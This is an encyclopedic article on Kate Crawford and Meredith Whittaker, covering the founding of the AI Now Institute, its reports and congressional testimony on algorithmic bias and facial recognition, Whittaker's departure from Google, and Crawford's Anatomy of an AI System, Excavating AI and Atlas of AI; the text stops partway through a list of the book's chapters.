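# Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker, founders of the AI Now Institute

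## How Crawford and Whittaker came to found the AI Now Institute

The AI Now Institute is a US research and policy organization that studies the social effects of artificial intelligence and the power of the companies that build it. Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker founded it at New York University in November 2017, while Crawford worked at Microsoft Research and Whittaker at Google. Crawford is an Australian media scholar who later wrote the book *Atlas of AI*. Whittaker left Google in 2019 and has been president of Signal, a non-profit messaging service, since 2022.

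Most of the AI that interested Crawford and Whittaker is machine learning, in which software finds patterns in a large set of examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. These examples, called training data, can be images, text, or police or hospital records. Skewed training data are one cause of algorithmic bias, in which an automated system makes systematic errors or produces unequal results for some groups of people. Another recurring term in the founders' work is concentration of power, which means that a few technology companies control data, computing power, money and distribution.

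### Crawford and the limits of data

Crawford earned a doctorate at the University of Sydney and was an associate professor of media research at the University of New South Wales before she joined Microsoft Research. Much of her early work was about how people use mobile phones and social media. The work that led most directly to AI Now was an article she wrote with danah boyd, a social scientist at Microsoft. They first presented the argument at a symposium in September 2011 as *Six Provocations for Big Data*, then published it in a journal in 2012 as *Critical Questions for Big Data*.

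"Big Data" was then the usual name for the large-scale analysis of digital records. In the definition that boyd and Crawford gave, it covered the technology for gathering and comparing large data sets, the analysis that draws claims from them, and a "mythology": the widespread belief that large data sets yield a higher and more objective kind of knowledge. Chris Anderson, the editor of *Wired*, had supplied a specimen of that belief in 2008, when he wrote that with enough data "the numbers speak for themselves". They answered with six claims:

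1. Big Data changes what counts as knowledge. Twitter and Facebook had poor archives, for instance, so researchers who relied on them mostly studied the present and the recent past.
2. Claims to objectivity and accuracy mislead. Somebody has to decide which variables to count and which to ignore, and in a large enough collection chance alone produces patterns.
3. Bigger data are not always better data, because size does not make a sample representative.
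4. Data lose meaning out of context. Phone records may show that a worker spends more time with colleagues than with a spouse, which does not make the colleagues more important.
5. The fact that data are accessible does not make it ethical to use them. In 2006 a Harvard-based group began gathering the Facebook profiles of 1,700 students, who did not know of it, and the "anonymous" data it released turned out to be partly traceable.
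6. Limited access creates new digital divides, with company researchers and rich universities on one side and everyone else on the other.

Twitter was their main example of how a huge sample can mislead, because a researcher with a hundred million tweets might still not know which population they came from. One person may run several accounts, several people may share one, and some accounts are programs, yet news reports on studies of tweets tended to dwell on how many millions of "people" the researchers had covered. By Twitter's own figures, 40 per cent of active users signed in only to read. A handful of companies could get the full stream of public tweets, while most researchers received roughly 10 per cent or 1 per cent of it and could not tell how Twitter had picked that share.

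Crawford later made nearly the same point about training data. In an interview with Microsoft Research (2018), she gave the example of Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of photographs for facial recognition. She said that about 79 per cent of the faces are male and 84 per cent white, so a system that learns from them will work best for white men.

Besides the quality of samples, boyd and Crawford discussed access to data. Social media companies decide who sees their data, so outsiders cannot check an insider's results, and researchers who depend on a company's permission have a reason to avoid questions it would dislike. This last point is a plausible inference from incentives, but boyd and Crawford cited no researcher who had dropped a question for that reason.

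At Microsoft, Crawford and her colleagues Hanna Wallach and Fernando Diaz founded FATE, a group working on fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics in machine learning. By early 2018 it had four members and was entering its third year. Product teams consulted the group when they suspected that a system might discriminate or had doubts about the data behind it. As part of the group's research, Crawford, Wallach and two outside scholars reviewed the computer science literature on bias. They found that it dealt mainly with what they called allocative harms, where a system denies someone a job, bail or credit. Much less of it dealt with representational harms, where a system demeans a group without withholding anything from a particular person. Crawford's example was an image search for "CEO" that returned rows of white men in suits, with a Barbie doll often appearing as the first woman.

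Crawford concluded from this that there is "no quick technical fix to bias". If police have long stopped and arrested people more in some neighbourhoods than in others, arrest records will over-represent people from those neighbourhoods, and so will a system that learns from the records, however carefully an engineer tunes it. Her claim that such a small group had an outsized effect is harder to judge, since she named no product that Microsoft had changed. The group still exists, and Microsoft Research's *FATE* page still lists her as a member.

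### The "blind spot" article

In October 2016 Crawford and the law professor Ryan Calo made the argument in *Nature*, in an article titled "There is a blind spot in AI research". Hospitals, courts, lenders and employers were already using AI, they wrote, but researchers had no agreed way to assess its lasting effects on people (Crawford and Calo 2016). As one example of unequal effects, they cited a 2013 study of Google searches, which found that first names common among Black people were 25 per cent more likely to bring up advertisements for a criminal-records search than names common among white people.

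They saw some value in each of the existing responses but thought them insufficient even together. Companies followed industry rules and fixed faults after they occurred, as Google did in 2015 when its image software labelled a Black couple as gorillas. Designers asked likely users about their values, but usually assumed that the system would go ahead. Commentators debated imagined cases, such as a superhuman machine that rules over people or a driverless car that must choose whom to kill. The car example, they pointed out, is little help to anyone deciding whether to invest in driverless cars or public transport.

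They instead proposed "social-systems analysis", in which sociologists, lawyers and historians would work alongside engineers to study a system's effects on everyone it touches. The analysis would run from conception through design and deployment to regulation. Their clearest example was a machine-learning system that predicted which hospital patients would develop complications from pneumonia. It worked well in most situations, but it recommended sending patients with asthma home, although asthma puts them at high risk. Hospital staff automatically sent asthma patients to intensive care, so these patients rarely appeared in the records as cases that had needed further care, and the software classified them as low-risk. Someone who knew the admission rules could have predicted this error, which would have been hard to find by examining only the algorithm.

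The case is a good one and supports the call for a wider kind of study. It gives less support to the article's other claim, that fears about AI's future were distracting researchers from the risks of systems already in use. Crawford and Calo gave no figures for effort or money diverted from current risks to future ones, and a field can work on both. Their method also has no stopping point, since it calls for an account of all possible effects on all parties, and they did not say what finding should be enough to halt a project.

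### Whittaker and open measurement at Google

Whittaker came to similar questions through internet infrastructure. She joined Google in 2006, soon after earning a degree in rhetoric and English literature from the University of California, Berkeley. She told the podcaster Guy Kawasaki in *Meredith Whittaker* that the job was customer support, though Google called it "Consumer Operations Associate". She learned about technology by taking classes at the company and asking engineers questions. One of them was Brian Kernighan, who shared an office with her and had co-written the standard book on the programming language C.

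By 2012 Whittaker was a programme manager in Google's research division and ran the company's part in Measurement Lab (M-Lab), according to the Berkman Center's *Scientifically Verifiable Broadband Policy* (2012). The biography on AI Now's site, *Meredith Whittaker*, names her as a co-founder of M-Lab, whereas M-Lab lists its founders as Google, the Open Technology Institute of the think tank New America, the PlanetLab Consortium and a group of academics. M-Lab traces the project to conversations that Vint Cerf, one of the internet's original designers, began in 2008 with researchers, who told him that they had too few well-connected servers to test against and no easy way to share large data sets. Google promised 36 servers in 12 locations for early 2009, according to Converge Digest's *Google Introduces Internet Measurement Lab* (2009).

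An internet user starts an M-Lab measurement by running a test in a web page or an app. The test exchanges data with an M-Lab server, which records how the connection performs. M-Lab publishes the raw record as files and in a database that anyone can query, and the test's code is also public. This lets a researcher or regulator repeat the calculation behind a published speed or do a different one. One tool, Glasnost, let users find out whether their provider was treating some kinds of traffic differently, for example by slowing BitTorrent file-sharing. By November 2012 the archive held more than 600 terabytes. In slides for a talk at Harvard, Whittaker and Gideon (2012) pointed to regulators in Greece, Austria, Cyprus and the United States that used or supported the platform.

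People who choose to run a speed test are not a random sample of subscribers, so M-Lab's archive shared a weakness with the Twitter data that boyd and Crawford had criticised. But outsiders could examine M-Lab's records and method and allow for this weakness.

That openness came under threat in the summer of 2012. For over two years the US telecoms regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), had based its broadband measurements on M-Lab's servers. Cerf (2012), in *Urgent M-LAB issue at FCC*, warned fellow researchers that under a new proposal the programme would use only servers run by internet providers, which would let the companies control the measurement of their own performance. Whittaker managed the protest letter and gathered the signatures. An FCC official, Henning Schulzrinne, responded within days. Sascha Meinrath, director of the Open Technology Institute, then circulated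 a document and wrote that the FCC had denied it existed (Meinrath, 2012). The complainants had a stake in the outcome. Cerf and Whittaker worked for Google, whose services reach the public over the providers' lines, and Meinrath was a co-founder of M-Lab.

The dispute over the FCC's plan was about who would run the servers, because whoever runs them decides what outsiders can check. Whittaker and Gideon closed their talk that November by urging the audience to ask, "is the data open, and why not?" M-Lab left New America for another non-profit host in 2019 and still puts all its data in the public domain, according to M-Lab's *After A Decade of Growth, Measurement Lab Spins Out of New America* (2019).

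Around 2013, when Whittaker had a budget to hand out at Google, someone asked her to fund a machine-learning system that would predict genocides. According to TIME's *Meredith Whittaker*, she wanted to know how the system would define genocide and what would happen if its output swayed a decision. She then studied how AI worked and concluded that it depended on data and computing power that only the richest technology companies had. This is concentration of power in the sense defined above, and M-Lab's remedy only partly addresses it, because a public data set is of limited use to people who cannot afford the computers to train a large system on it. When Whittaker told the story years later, she credited the genocide proposal and Edward Snowden's disclosures about US government surveillance with changing her mind. She did not mention M-Lab, so its part in her thinking is an inference from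 the work she did there.

Whittaker also founded Google's Open Research Group, which worked with universities and open-source programmers. The group worked on privacy, security, measuring net neutrality (whether providers treat all internet traffic alike) and, later, the social consequences of AI. She spoke about AI's harms around the world and hoped to persuade Google to change course. She told Kawasaki that by about 2017 she had noticed that people applauded her speeches but the decisions did not change.

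### From the White House symposium to NYU

A series of US government workshops brought Crawford's and Whittaker's careers together in 2016. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy was preparing a report on the future of AI, and between May and July it held workshops in Seattle, Pittsburgh, Washington and New York. Crawford and Calo helped to organise the series. Crawford and Whittaker led the New York event, a July symposium on the near-term effects of AI, which covered inequality, labour, ethics and healthcare. The first *AI Now Report* came out of the symposium, and the institute took the name AI Now.

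In *Nature* that October, Crawford and Calo called for the kind of long study that a single symposium could not do. Crawford told Microsoft Research that one of the main motives for AI Now was the need for a university centre where people from every discipline could work on these questions together. After a second symposium in 2017, she and Whittaker launched the institute at NYU on 15 November. NYU Tandon's *New Artificial Intelligence Research Institute Launches* lists six parts of the university that backed it: the schools of engineering, business, law and education, the Courant mathematics institute and the Center for Data Science. The American Civil Liberties Union joined as a partner to help direct the work towards the communities that AI affected most. The advisory board included a California Supreme Court justice, the head of the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Harvard computer scientist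 Cynthia Dwork. NYU called AI Now the first institute of its kind, and the first AI research institute founded and led by women.

The institute started with four research areas. Bias and inclusion covered skewed training data and the people it leaves out or misrepresents. Labour and automation covered AI's effects on work. Rights and liberties covered decisions such as who gets out of jail or who gets pulled out of line at an airport, both of which Crawford mentioned at the launch. Safety and civil infrastructure covered machine learning in places like hospitals and the power grid. Labour was the only one of the 2016 themes to keep its name. Concentration of power was not a separate area, although Crawford told the launch audience that new tools are "deeply connected to power".

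Both founders kept their company posts, Crawford as a principal researcher at Microsoft and Whittaker as head of Open Research at Google. These jobs gave them inside knowledge of such companies that few academics had. But in 2012 boyd and Crawford had warned about researchers who depend on a company's goodwill, and that warning now applied to Crawford and Whittaker. Basing the institute at NYU only partly solved the problem, because Microsoft and Google still employed them.

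## The agenda they gave AI Now, and Whittaker's break with Google

Between 2016 and 2019 AI Now published four annual reports, each with a list of recommendations. The early lists dealt mostly with making automated systems fairer and easier to inspect. By 2019 the institute wanted governments to ban some uses, and it wanted workers and the people subject to a system to have a say in whether it was used.

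### Four annual reports

According to Boing Boing's *The AI Now Report* (2016), the 2016 report's recommendations included more diversity among AI researchers, a role in oversight for marginalised people, and changes to two US laws on hacking and copyright to make clear that neither prevents independent audits. Participants in an experts' workshop had also pointed out that only a handful of large organisations could afford to train AI. The founders were therefore aware of the concentration of power from the start, but they had not yet called for reducing it. Audits would let outsiders inspect the big companies' systems but would not make those companies less dominant.

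A year later, the *AI Now 2017 Report* (Campolo, Sanfilippo and colleagues, 2017), which Crawford and Whittaker co-wrote, made ten recommendations. The boldest was that agencies responsible for criminal justice, health care, welfare and education should stop using "black box" systems, which outsiders cannot examine. The full text of that recommendation was milder, setting public auditing, testing and review as the minimum. In AI Now Institute's *AI Experts Want to End Black Box Algorithms in Government*, Crawford argued that people deserve the same due process whether a human or an algorithm makes decisions about them, and that an agency can disclose how a system performs without publishing its code.

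Houston's school district rated its teachers with a vendor's secret formula, and the teachers could not check their scores. A federal district court ruled only that their due-process claim could go to trial. Nextgov's *If the US Government Can't Explain AI's Decisions It Shouldn't Use It* (2017) wrongly reported that a circuit court had found a violation of the teachers' rights. The actual ruling still supported AI Now's point that people cannot contest a score if nobody will explain it.

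Most of the other 2017 recommendations were for companies. AI Now said companies should test systems before release and monitor them afterwards, keep records of where training data came from, and hire social scientists and lawyers with decision-making power.

Whittaker, Crawford and colleagues changed tone in *AI Now Report 2018* (2018), now asking governments to regulate AI through the agencies that already oversee each sector. They argued that a single national AI safety body would lack the expertise to deal with both hospitals and courts. They also wanted ordinary employees to have seats on technology companies' boards. The AI Now Institute's *2019 AI Now Report* (2019) stated that its analysis centered on the growing imbalance of power between those who use AI and those subject to it.

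| Issue | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque systems in public agencies | Core agencies should stop using them; public audits as a minimum | Vendors should waive trade secrecy so that others can audit their systems | Lawmakers should require oversight of surveillance that joins public and private systems |
| Facial recognition | No recommendation | Strict national laws, with a right for communities to refuse it | A halt in policing, schools, jobs and other sensitive areas until studies and rules are in place |
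| Affect recognition | No recommendation | Strict regulation | A ban in important decisions |
| Worker organising | No recommendation, only more research on AI in hiring and management | Companies should protect organisers, objectors and whistleblowers | Workers should be able to contest AI at work, with unions' help; technology workers should know what they are building |

Affect recognition is software that claims to read emotion or character from faces, voices or bodies. In The Intercept's *Artificial Intelligence Experts Issue Urgent Warning Against Facial Scanning* (2018), the founders gave as examples Faception, which claimed to detect terrorists from their faces, and HireVue, which used video of job applicants to predict their performance at work. The proposed ban rested on doubts about whether such software can work at all. Facial recognition can work, so the proposed halt to it needed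 a different argument.

### Two kinds of harm, and a review before purchase

Part of that argument goes back to *The Trouble with Bias*, a lecture that Crawford gave in December 2017 at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. She used the distinction from her work at Microsoft between harms of allocation and harms of representation. Uber's face check caused a harm of allocation when it failed to recognise some transgender drivers and locked them out of their accounts, so they could not work. Campolo and colleagues described a harm of representation, in which language software that learns from 1990s internet writing may associate "female" with "receptionist". If an employer then uses the software to rank applicants, someone can also lose out on a job because of the stereotype.

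Engineers can count refusals but have no obvious way to count the damage a stereotype does, so the distinction showed that a system could pass a statistical fairness test and still do harm. Both categories, however, concern how a system treats different groups, so neither quite fits a system that treats every group alike and gives a landlord or a police force new control over all of them.

For public agencies, AI Now's main proposal was the algorithmic impact assessment, a public review of an automated system's likely effects before an agency uses it. Dillon Reisman, Jason Schultz, Crawford and Whittaker set out its five parts in April 2018:

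1. The agency assesses its existing and proposed systems for bias and other effects on the communities concerned.
2. It gives outside researchers a way to examine the systems and follow their effects over time.
3. Before it acquires a system, it tells the public what it counts as an automated decision system, which ones it has or wants, and how it has assessed them.
4. It invites comments from the public and answers open questions.
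5. The government gives people a way to challenge a poor assessment, or a harmful use that the agency has failed to correct.

The third part matters most in practice because people cannot question a system they do not know about. Inverse's *AI Research Institute Outlines Responsible Algorithm Recommendations* quoted AI Now's view that disclosure alone would "go a long way" towards showing where research was needed.

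Such an outside review before launch might have prevented harm in Arkansas. The state used an algorithm to set home care hours for chronically ill patients on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. Whittaker (2019) told Congress in *Artificial Intelligence* that an error left many with far too little care. Some patients sat in their own waste or could not get food when they were hungry. The error became known only after Legal Aid of Arkansas sued and audited the system.

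The proposal's weakness was that the agency would still judge its own system, and the public could object but not refuse. Whittaker also told Congress that Canada had adopted the framework. This was an overstatement, because Canadian officials fill in a questionnaire that scores a system's risk, and the rules don't require a public comment period. By January 2020 she was going beyond public comment and asking that communities have decision-making power over whether anyone used such systems on them.

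### Who builds the systems

In April 2019 Sarah Myers West, a researcher at the institute, published *Discriminating Systems* with Whittaker and Crawford after a year's study of diversity in the AI industry. Whittaker gave Congress its main figures that June. Women made up 10 per cent of research staff at Google and 15 per cent at Facebook, and 18 per cent of authors at leading AI conferences. More than 80 per cent of AI professors were men. Across each company as a whole, not only its AI teams, Black workers made up 2.5 per cent of employees at Google and 4 per cent at Facebook and Microsoft. VentureBeat's *How Google treats Meredith Whittaker is important to potential AI whistleblowers* quoted the study, which called the state of the field "alarming".

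West, Whittaker and Crawford treated discrimination in the workplace and bias in the product as one problem. The figures show that the workforce was unrepresentative, but not that this caused the biased products. Facial recognition tests by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US agency, gave a better clue to the cause. Most of the algorithms it tested in 2019 wrongly matched Asian faces more often than white ones, but some algorithms from Asian developers showed no such gap. Charles Romine of NIST suggested that training data might explain this, although the agency had not investigated the cause. If he was right, a diverse team using the same skewed data would build the same faulty system, unless someone on the team noticed the skew.

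### "Ensuring accuracy will not make it safe"

In her two appearances before Congress, Whittaker made her fullest case that bias was not the central problem. On 26 June 2019, she told the House science committee about an algorithm that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) used to decide whether to detain immigrants or release them on bond. ICE had changed the algorithm several times to curb its officers' harshness, but in 2017 altered it so that it could only recommend detention. That year the agency detained more than 43,000 immigrants with no criminal history, over three times as many as the year before. The new government's policy probably explains much of the rise, but that is consistent with Whittaker's point, because ICE controlled the algorithm and could undo any correction for bias.

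She applied the same reasoning to facial recognition before the House oversight committee on 15 January 2020. Whittaker (2020), in *Facial Recognition Technology (Part III)*, began with the technology's errors, which fall most heavily on people who already face discrimination. She then turned to its users, who are usually employers, landlords or the police. The people they observe often do not know about it or cannot refuse. A more accurate system would give those users more control. In Brooklyn, for instance, a landlord wanted to replace tenants' key fobs with face scans. The tenants feared that he would use the scans to harass and evict them, and an error-free scanner would have made that easier.

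This led her to object to relying on audits. A standard audit runs a system on a fixed set of test images and measures its errors, so it finds only the problems its designers chose to test for. Labeled Faces in the Wild, the collection whose skew Crawford had criticised, was a standard test of this kind for years, and developers could report high accuracy on it while their systems worked mainly for white men. An audit also doesn't cover who will buy the system or what they will use it for. Whittaker warned of "checkbox certification", in which a vendor uses a passing result to present a product as safe and fair for any use. She called standards "a step in the right direction" but wanted lawmakers to halt facial recognition in sensitive areas first.

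Mark Meadows, a Republican on the committee, had already made a similar argument. According to the U.S. House transcript, he predicted that developers would eliminate false matches within months. A test by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had wrongly matched his colleague Jimmy Gomez with a police mugshot, but Meadows was more worried that the government would identify Gomez correctly and misuse the result.

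Two other witnesses argued for audits, Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, and Jake Parker of the Security Industry Association. Castro (2020), in *Facial Recognition Technology (Part III)*, argued that audits separate good systems from bad ones. NIST had tested 189 algorithms on 18.27 million images, and some of the most accurate ones for searching a database had no detectable gap in false matches between groups. The ACLU had tested Amazon's software at a confidence threshold of 80 per cent, although Amazon recommended 99 per cent for police. Castro wanted NIST to test more kinds of systems. He also wanted the federal government to set limits on error rates by age, race and sex for any system it bought, so vendors would have to improve or lose sales.

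Public audits had already produced this effect. Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini, whose work Whittaker cited, found in 2019 that Microsoft, IBM and Face++ had sharply reduced their errors on darker-skinned women after an earlier audit named the companies. Whittaker's own evidence of bias came from audits, so her argument depends on them even though she did not treat them as decisive.

The witnesses cited the same NIST study for opposite purposes. Whittaker told the committee that some systems were "100 times less accurate" for Black and Asian people. The NIST figure compared false-match rates, and one rate can be many times another even when both are small. Suppose an algorithm wrongly matches two white strangers once in 100,000 comparisons and two Black strangers once in 1,000. The second rate is 100 times the first, but both are below 1 per cent. Parker could therefore say that only four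 of 116 algorithms had false-match rates above 1 per cent for any group. But if police compared one face with a million mugshots, even an error rate of one in 1,000 would produce about 1,000 false matches.

Whittaker also reported an average error rate of 96 per cent in eight police trials in London, a figure that needs similar care. It is the share of the system's alerts that picked out the wrong person, not the share of all the faces it scanned.

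Her main argument still holds after these corrections because it does not depend on the error rate. In a Florida case she described, prosecutors used a low-confidence match against a man named Willie Allen Lynch, and the defence did not learn of the match or its weakness. A rule on disclosing evidence could have prevented this, but no accuracy test would have. Parker conceded that NIST works with fixed sets of photographs, and that only testing a system in use can show how well it performs there.

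Her warning that audits legitimise harmful systems is less well supported. It was a prediction, and she gave no example of an audit legitimising a harmful product. The halt she proposed also had no clear end. It would last until the risks were "fully studied", which is as open-ended as the social-systems analysis that Crawford and Calo had proposed in 2016. As an example of the problems with broad bans, Castro pointed out that San Francisco's ban on government use had accidentally covered city employees' iPhones.

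Each side also claimed public support on weak evidence. Whittaker cited the cities that had banned government use, but a few council votes do not show what most people want. Castro cited his organisation's poll, in which 26 per cent favoured strict limits. The follow-up questions mentioned possible losses of safety or convenience, and support fell to 18 per cent when the loss was to public safety.

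### Protest and resignation at Google

In her June 2019 testimony, Whittaker called organising by workers and activists one of the main checks on AI. She had taken part in such organising at Google, where the first large protest was about military work. In March 2018 employees and the public learned that Google was building AI for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to analyse drone footage. More than 3,000 employees signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, arguing that the company should not be "in the business of war". On 1 June Google told staff that it would not renew the contract. The Pentagon continued the programme with other contractors, although SiliconANGLE (2019) later wrote that Maven "was scrapped".

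A week after that decision, Google published AI principles that included a promise not to build technology that violates human rights. In August, reporters revealed that it was developing a censored search engine for China. Whittaker told Congress that the company had never explained how the project fit its principles, and that it seemed to have dropped the work after protests by staff and the public. She took this as evidence that ethics codes do little without outside enforcement.

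Google employees walked out in November 2018 after the *New York Times* reported that the company had paid Andy Rubin, the former head of Android, $90 million following an allegation of sexual misconduct, which he denied. *Silicon Republic* reported that another executive received $45 million after an employee accused him of groping her. Employees who made such complaints had to take them to private arbitration instead of court. Whittaker helped organise the protest, and some 20,000 people took part (Kowitt, 2019). Google ended compulsory arbitration for its employees the following February.

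In March 2019 Google announced an outside council on AI ethics. Employees objected to one member, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender rights and immigration. Whittaker publicly denounced James's appointment, according to Daily Maverick's *Google protest leader Meredith Whittaker is leaving the company* (2019). Google dissolved the council in early April, little more than a week after announcing it.

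On 22 April news outlets reported on an internal letter from Whittaker and Claire Stapleton, another organiser of the walkout. HuffPost Canada's *Google Walkout Organizers Claim Retaliation* printed the text. Whittaker wrote that just after the council's end was announced, she had learned her role would change "dramatically", and that to stay at Google she would have to give up her work on AI ethics and at AI Now. Stapleton had been told she would be demoted, but the company reversed the decision after she hired a lawyer, according to Boing Boing. A Google spokeswoman denied any retaliation and said the company regularly reorganised teams and gave people new assignments.

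The timing fits Whittaker's account but does not prove a motive. She had co-founded AI Now with Google's knowledge and had worked on it for more than a year before the walkout, so a sudden demand to stop needed a more specific explanation than routine reorganisation. Google did not give one in its statement. She left Google in July 2019, after 13 years.

### Could company employees run an independent critic?

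Campolo and colleagues, including Crawford and Whittaker, credited the MacArthur Foundation, a private charity, with supporting their 2017 report. The founders disclosed their company jobs on the title page of the 2018 report, which lists Whittaker at AI Now and Google Open Research, and Crawford at AI Now and Microsoft Research. Microsoft Research also lists the 2017 report on its own site.

In her 2019 testimony, Whittaker cited the scholar Ben Wagner, who argued that companies can use talk of ethics to escape regulation. In *The Invention of "Ethical AI"*, published in The Intercept that December, the researcher Rodrigo Ochigame made a similar case about academic work with industry ties.

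AI Now's published positions do not fit that pattern well. The institute asked for binding law, and from 2018 it criticised both founders' employers by name over military or immigration contracts. Whittaker criticised Google's principles before Congress while she still worked there. Crawford stayed at Microsoft, and AI Now's 2019 report still named the company among those pursuing military and surveillance contracts. Readers cannot tell from the published work which questions the founders did not pursue, and that was the danger boyd and Crawford had described in 2012. If Whittaker's account of April 2019 is right, she could keep her position at AI Now only as long as her manager allowed it.

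Whittaker developed the wider argument in *The Steep Cost of Capture*, a 2021 article in the magazine *Interactions*. She wrote that the AI advances of the previous decade came mainly from data and computing power held by a few companies, rather than from new scientific ideas. University researchers who wanted to do such work needed the companies' money, computers or goodwill, which gave the companies influence over what the public could learn about AI. She compared this to the US military's influence on science during the Cold War. Anyone who wants to train a large model depends on these companies, but researchers who study court records, contracts or working conditions, as much of AI Now's staff did, depend on them less. AI Now's founders were tied to the companies mainly through their jobs, which they could leave, as Whittaker did.

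### AI Now after the founders

By 2023 neither founder ran AI Now, which had left NYU and become independent. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, who had worked on its annual reports, led it instead. Whittaker had gone to the Federal Trade Commission and then to Signal, and Crawford had become a research professor at the University of Southern California while remaining at Microsoft Research.

They kept the later part of the founders' agenda. Their 2023 report, *Confronting Tech Power*, extended Whittaker's 2020 argument in a chapter on moving "beyond audits". *Artificial Power* (2025), by Kate Brennan, Kak and West, concentrated on the companies' hold over markets and infrastructure. It gave little space to technical tests for bias, which had taken up much of the 2017 report. Worker organising, absent from the 2017 recommendations, was now one of the main parts of their plan for action.

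## Crawford's work from Anatomy of an AI System to Calculating Empires

While AI Now was lobbying for new rules, Crawford was also working with artists to show people what an AI system consists of. She calls what they found extraction, the taking of minerals, labour and data that AI depends on. Between 2018 and 2023 she pursued the idea in two maps, an exhibition and a book.

### One Amazon Echo, from mine to waste

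*Anatomy of an AI System* (Crawford and Joler, 2018) is a large diagram and a 21-part essay about a single product, the Amazon Echo, a speaker that answers spoken requests. Crawford's co-author, Vladan Joler, is an artist and researcher at the University of Novi Sad in Serbia. The diagram follows the Echo's materials from left to right, through mining, smelting, manufacture, assembly, shipping and use to the waste dump. From top to bottom, it runs from the person talking to the Echo to the store of human speech, text and images that such systems learn from.

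The diagram's basic unit is a triangle adapted from Karl Marx, in which workers use tools on a resource to make a product. That product becomes the resource in the next triangle, so ore becomes metal and metal becomes components. Crawford and Joler noted the hazards and incomes at each stage. They also included the Echo's owner in the diagram, because a customer who rewords a question does a kind of unpaid work by showing Amazon that the first answer failed.

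The method reveals harms that no test of the Echo's accuracy would measure, but some of the examples fit poorly. Two of the most vivid, lithium from Bolivia's salt flats and cobalt from Congolese mines, are battery metals, but the Echo runs on mains power and needs a battery only with a portable base. Crawford and Joler also calculated that a child earning a dollar a day in a mine would need over 700,000 years to match one day's income in early 2018 for Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive. The arithmetic is correct, but the $275 million a day they gave for Bezos came from an index of billionaires' net worth, so they were comparing a wage with a rise in share prices.

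Most of this supply chain would look the same for an ordinary speaker. Crawford and Joler argued that AI differs from other consumer technology mainly in its reliance on huge amounts of human-made data. They did not estimate how much mining or labour one Echo requires, and wrote that a full accounting was almost impossible.

### What ImageNet called people

Crawford examined the data side with the artist Trevor Paglen. Their main subject was ImageNet, a collection of 14 million labelled pictures that researchers at Princeton and Stanford introduced in 2009. The researchers took a list of nouns from WordNet, a database of English words, and downloaded pictures for each noun from search engines. They then paid online workers to check that the pictures matched.

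In *Excavating AI* (2019), Crawford and Paglen examined the assumptions made by the creators of such collections at three levels: the whole tree of categories, individual categories and individual labelled pictures. ImageNet had more than 2,800 categories for people, including "loser", "kleptomaniac" and a number of racial slurs. It also had separate categories for assistant and associate professors, although a person's academic rank isn't visible in their face.

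To let people see this, they trained a model on only the person categories and put it online as ImageNet Roulette. A visitor uploaded a photograph, and the program found the face and returned a label. ImageNet Roulette went viral in September 2019, as their exhibition *Training Humans* opened at the Fondazione Prada in Milan. White users often got absurd job titles, while people of colour reported being labelled with racist slurs, according to Ruiz (2019) in *The Art Newspaper*.

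ImageNet Roulette showed what was in the data, but not how products in use behaved. Most researchers used a subset of 1,000 ImageNet categories, only three of which described people: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player. Crawford and Paglen acknowledged that ImageNet was usually used for object recognition.

Five days after the exhibition opened, ImageNet's team announced a clean-up. Yang, Qinami and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Fairer Datasets*, had judged 1,593 of the 2,832 person categories offensive, or offensive in some contexts. Removing them would take out 600,040 images and leave 577,244. The team also looked for harmless categories that can't be recognised from a photograph, such as "philanthropist". In the full paper, also called *Towards Fairer Datasets*, they concluded that at most 158 categories should stay. In March 2021 ImageNet (2021) announced that it had removed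 2,702 categories, which leaves 130.

Yang and colleagues had started the clean-up in September 2018 and blocked downloads of the person images in January 2019, so the exhibition did not start it, although the headline of Ruiz's article linked the removal to the art project. The exhibition may have hastened the announcement. Crawford and Paglen thanked Olga Russakovsky, one of the ImageNet researchers, in their acknowledgements, which suggests that the two groups were in contact.

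Crawford and Paglen did not think deletion was enough. Other researchers had already copied such collections many times, and once the originals disappeared, nobody could trace a fault in a working system back to its source. Crawford and Paglen also argued that there is no neutral way to classify people. For example, after critics showed that IBM's software often failed on darker-skinned faces, IBM gathered almost a million photographs from Flickr and measured features such as skull shape to make the collection more diverse. They saw a resemblance to nineteenth-century race science. They are right that somebody always has to choose the categories, but some choices are easier to defend than others. Yang and colleagues' test gives a reason to drop "philanthropist" and keep "swimmer", a category that might help a system detect drowning.

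### Faces shown without permission

*Training Humans* also displayed photographs from JAFFE, a set of 213 pictures of ten Japanese women posing facial expressions. Michael Lyons, who made the set with two colleagues in 1996, said that the women had agreed only to non-commercial scientific use. Crawford and Paglen had criticised ImageNet's makers for using people's photographs without their knowledge. Lyons (2020), in *Excavating "Excavating AI"*, objected that the pair had shown the JAFFE pictures in Milan, and at a Prada event in a Paris restaurant, without asking anyone. Photographs of the displays spread online, and Getty Images offered for sale one that clearly showed the face of one of the women. She was "shocked and dismayed" when Lyons told her.

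Crawford said in an interview that anyone who saw their own face, or one they knew, could have it removed, and that people in such collections rarely have that choice. The Fondazione Prada said that the exhibition counted as non-commercial scientific research. Neither reply meets the objection, because the women had no particular reason to know about a show in Milan, and consent has to come before the pictures are shown. Crawford and Paglen knew of a way to avoid the problem, since they had blacked out faces in some of the ImageNet pictures in their essay.

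Lyons (2021), in *"Excavating AI" Re-excavated*, also disputed Crawford and Paglen's description of JAFFE as a set intended to teach machines to recognise emotions. He and his colleagues had made it to test a model of how the brain's visual system represents faces, and had warned users that the expressions were never pure examples of one emotion. Crawford and Paglen were wrong about its purpose, but by Lyons's own account JAFFE became a common benchmark for expression-reading software. Lyons wrote that the journal *AI & Society* had retracted its reprint of the essay by mid-2021. Crawford and Paglen's *Correction to: Excavating AI*, published there that year, still directs readers to the original article.

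### *Atlas of AI*

Crawford brought this research together in *Atlas of AI* (2021). She called it an atlas because it joins views at different scales, and she presented it as a partial account. Its argument runs through six chapters and a conclusion:

1. *Earth* follows AI back to lithium mines, rare-earth processing and power stations, to show that "the cloud" is a heavy industry.
2. *Labor* covers Amazon warehouses, where software sets the pace of work, and the people who label data for pennies. Crawford argues that AI often controls workers instead of replacing them.
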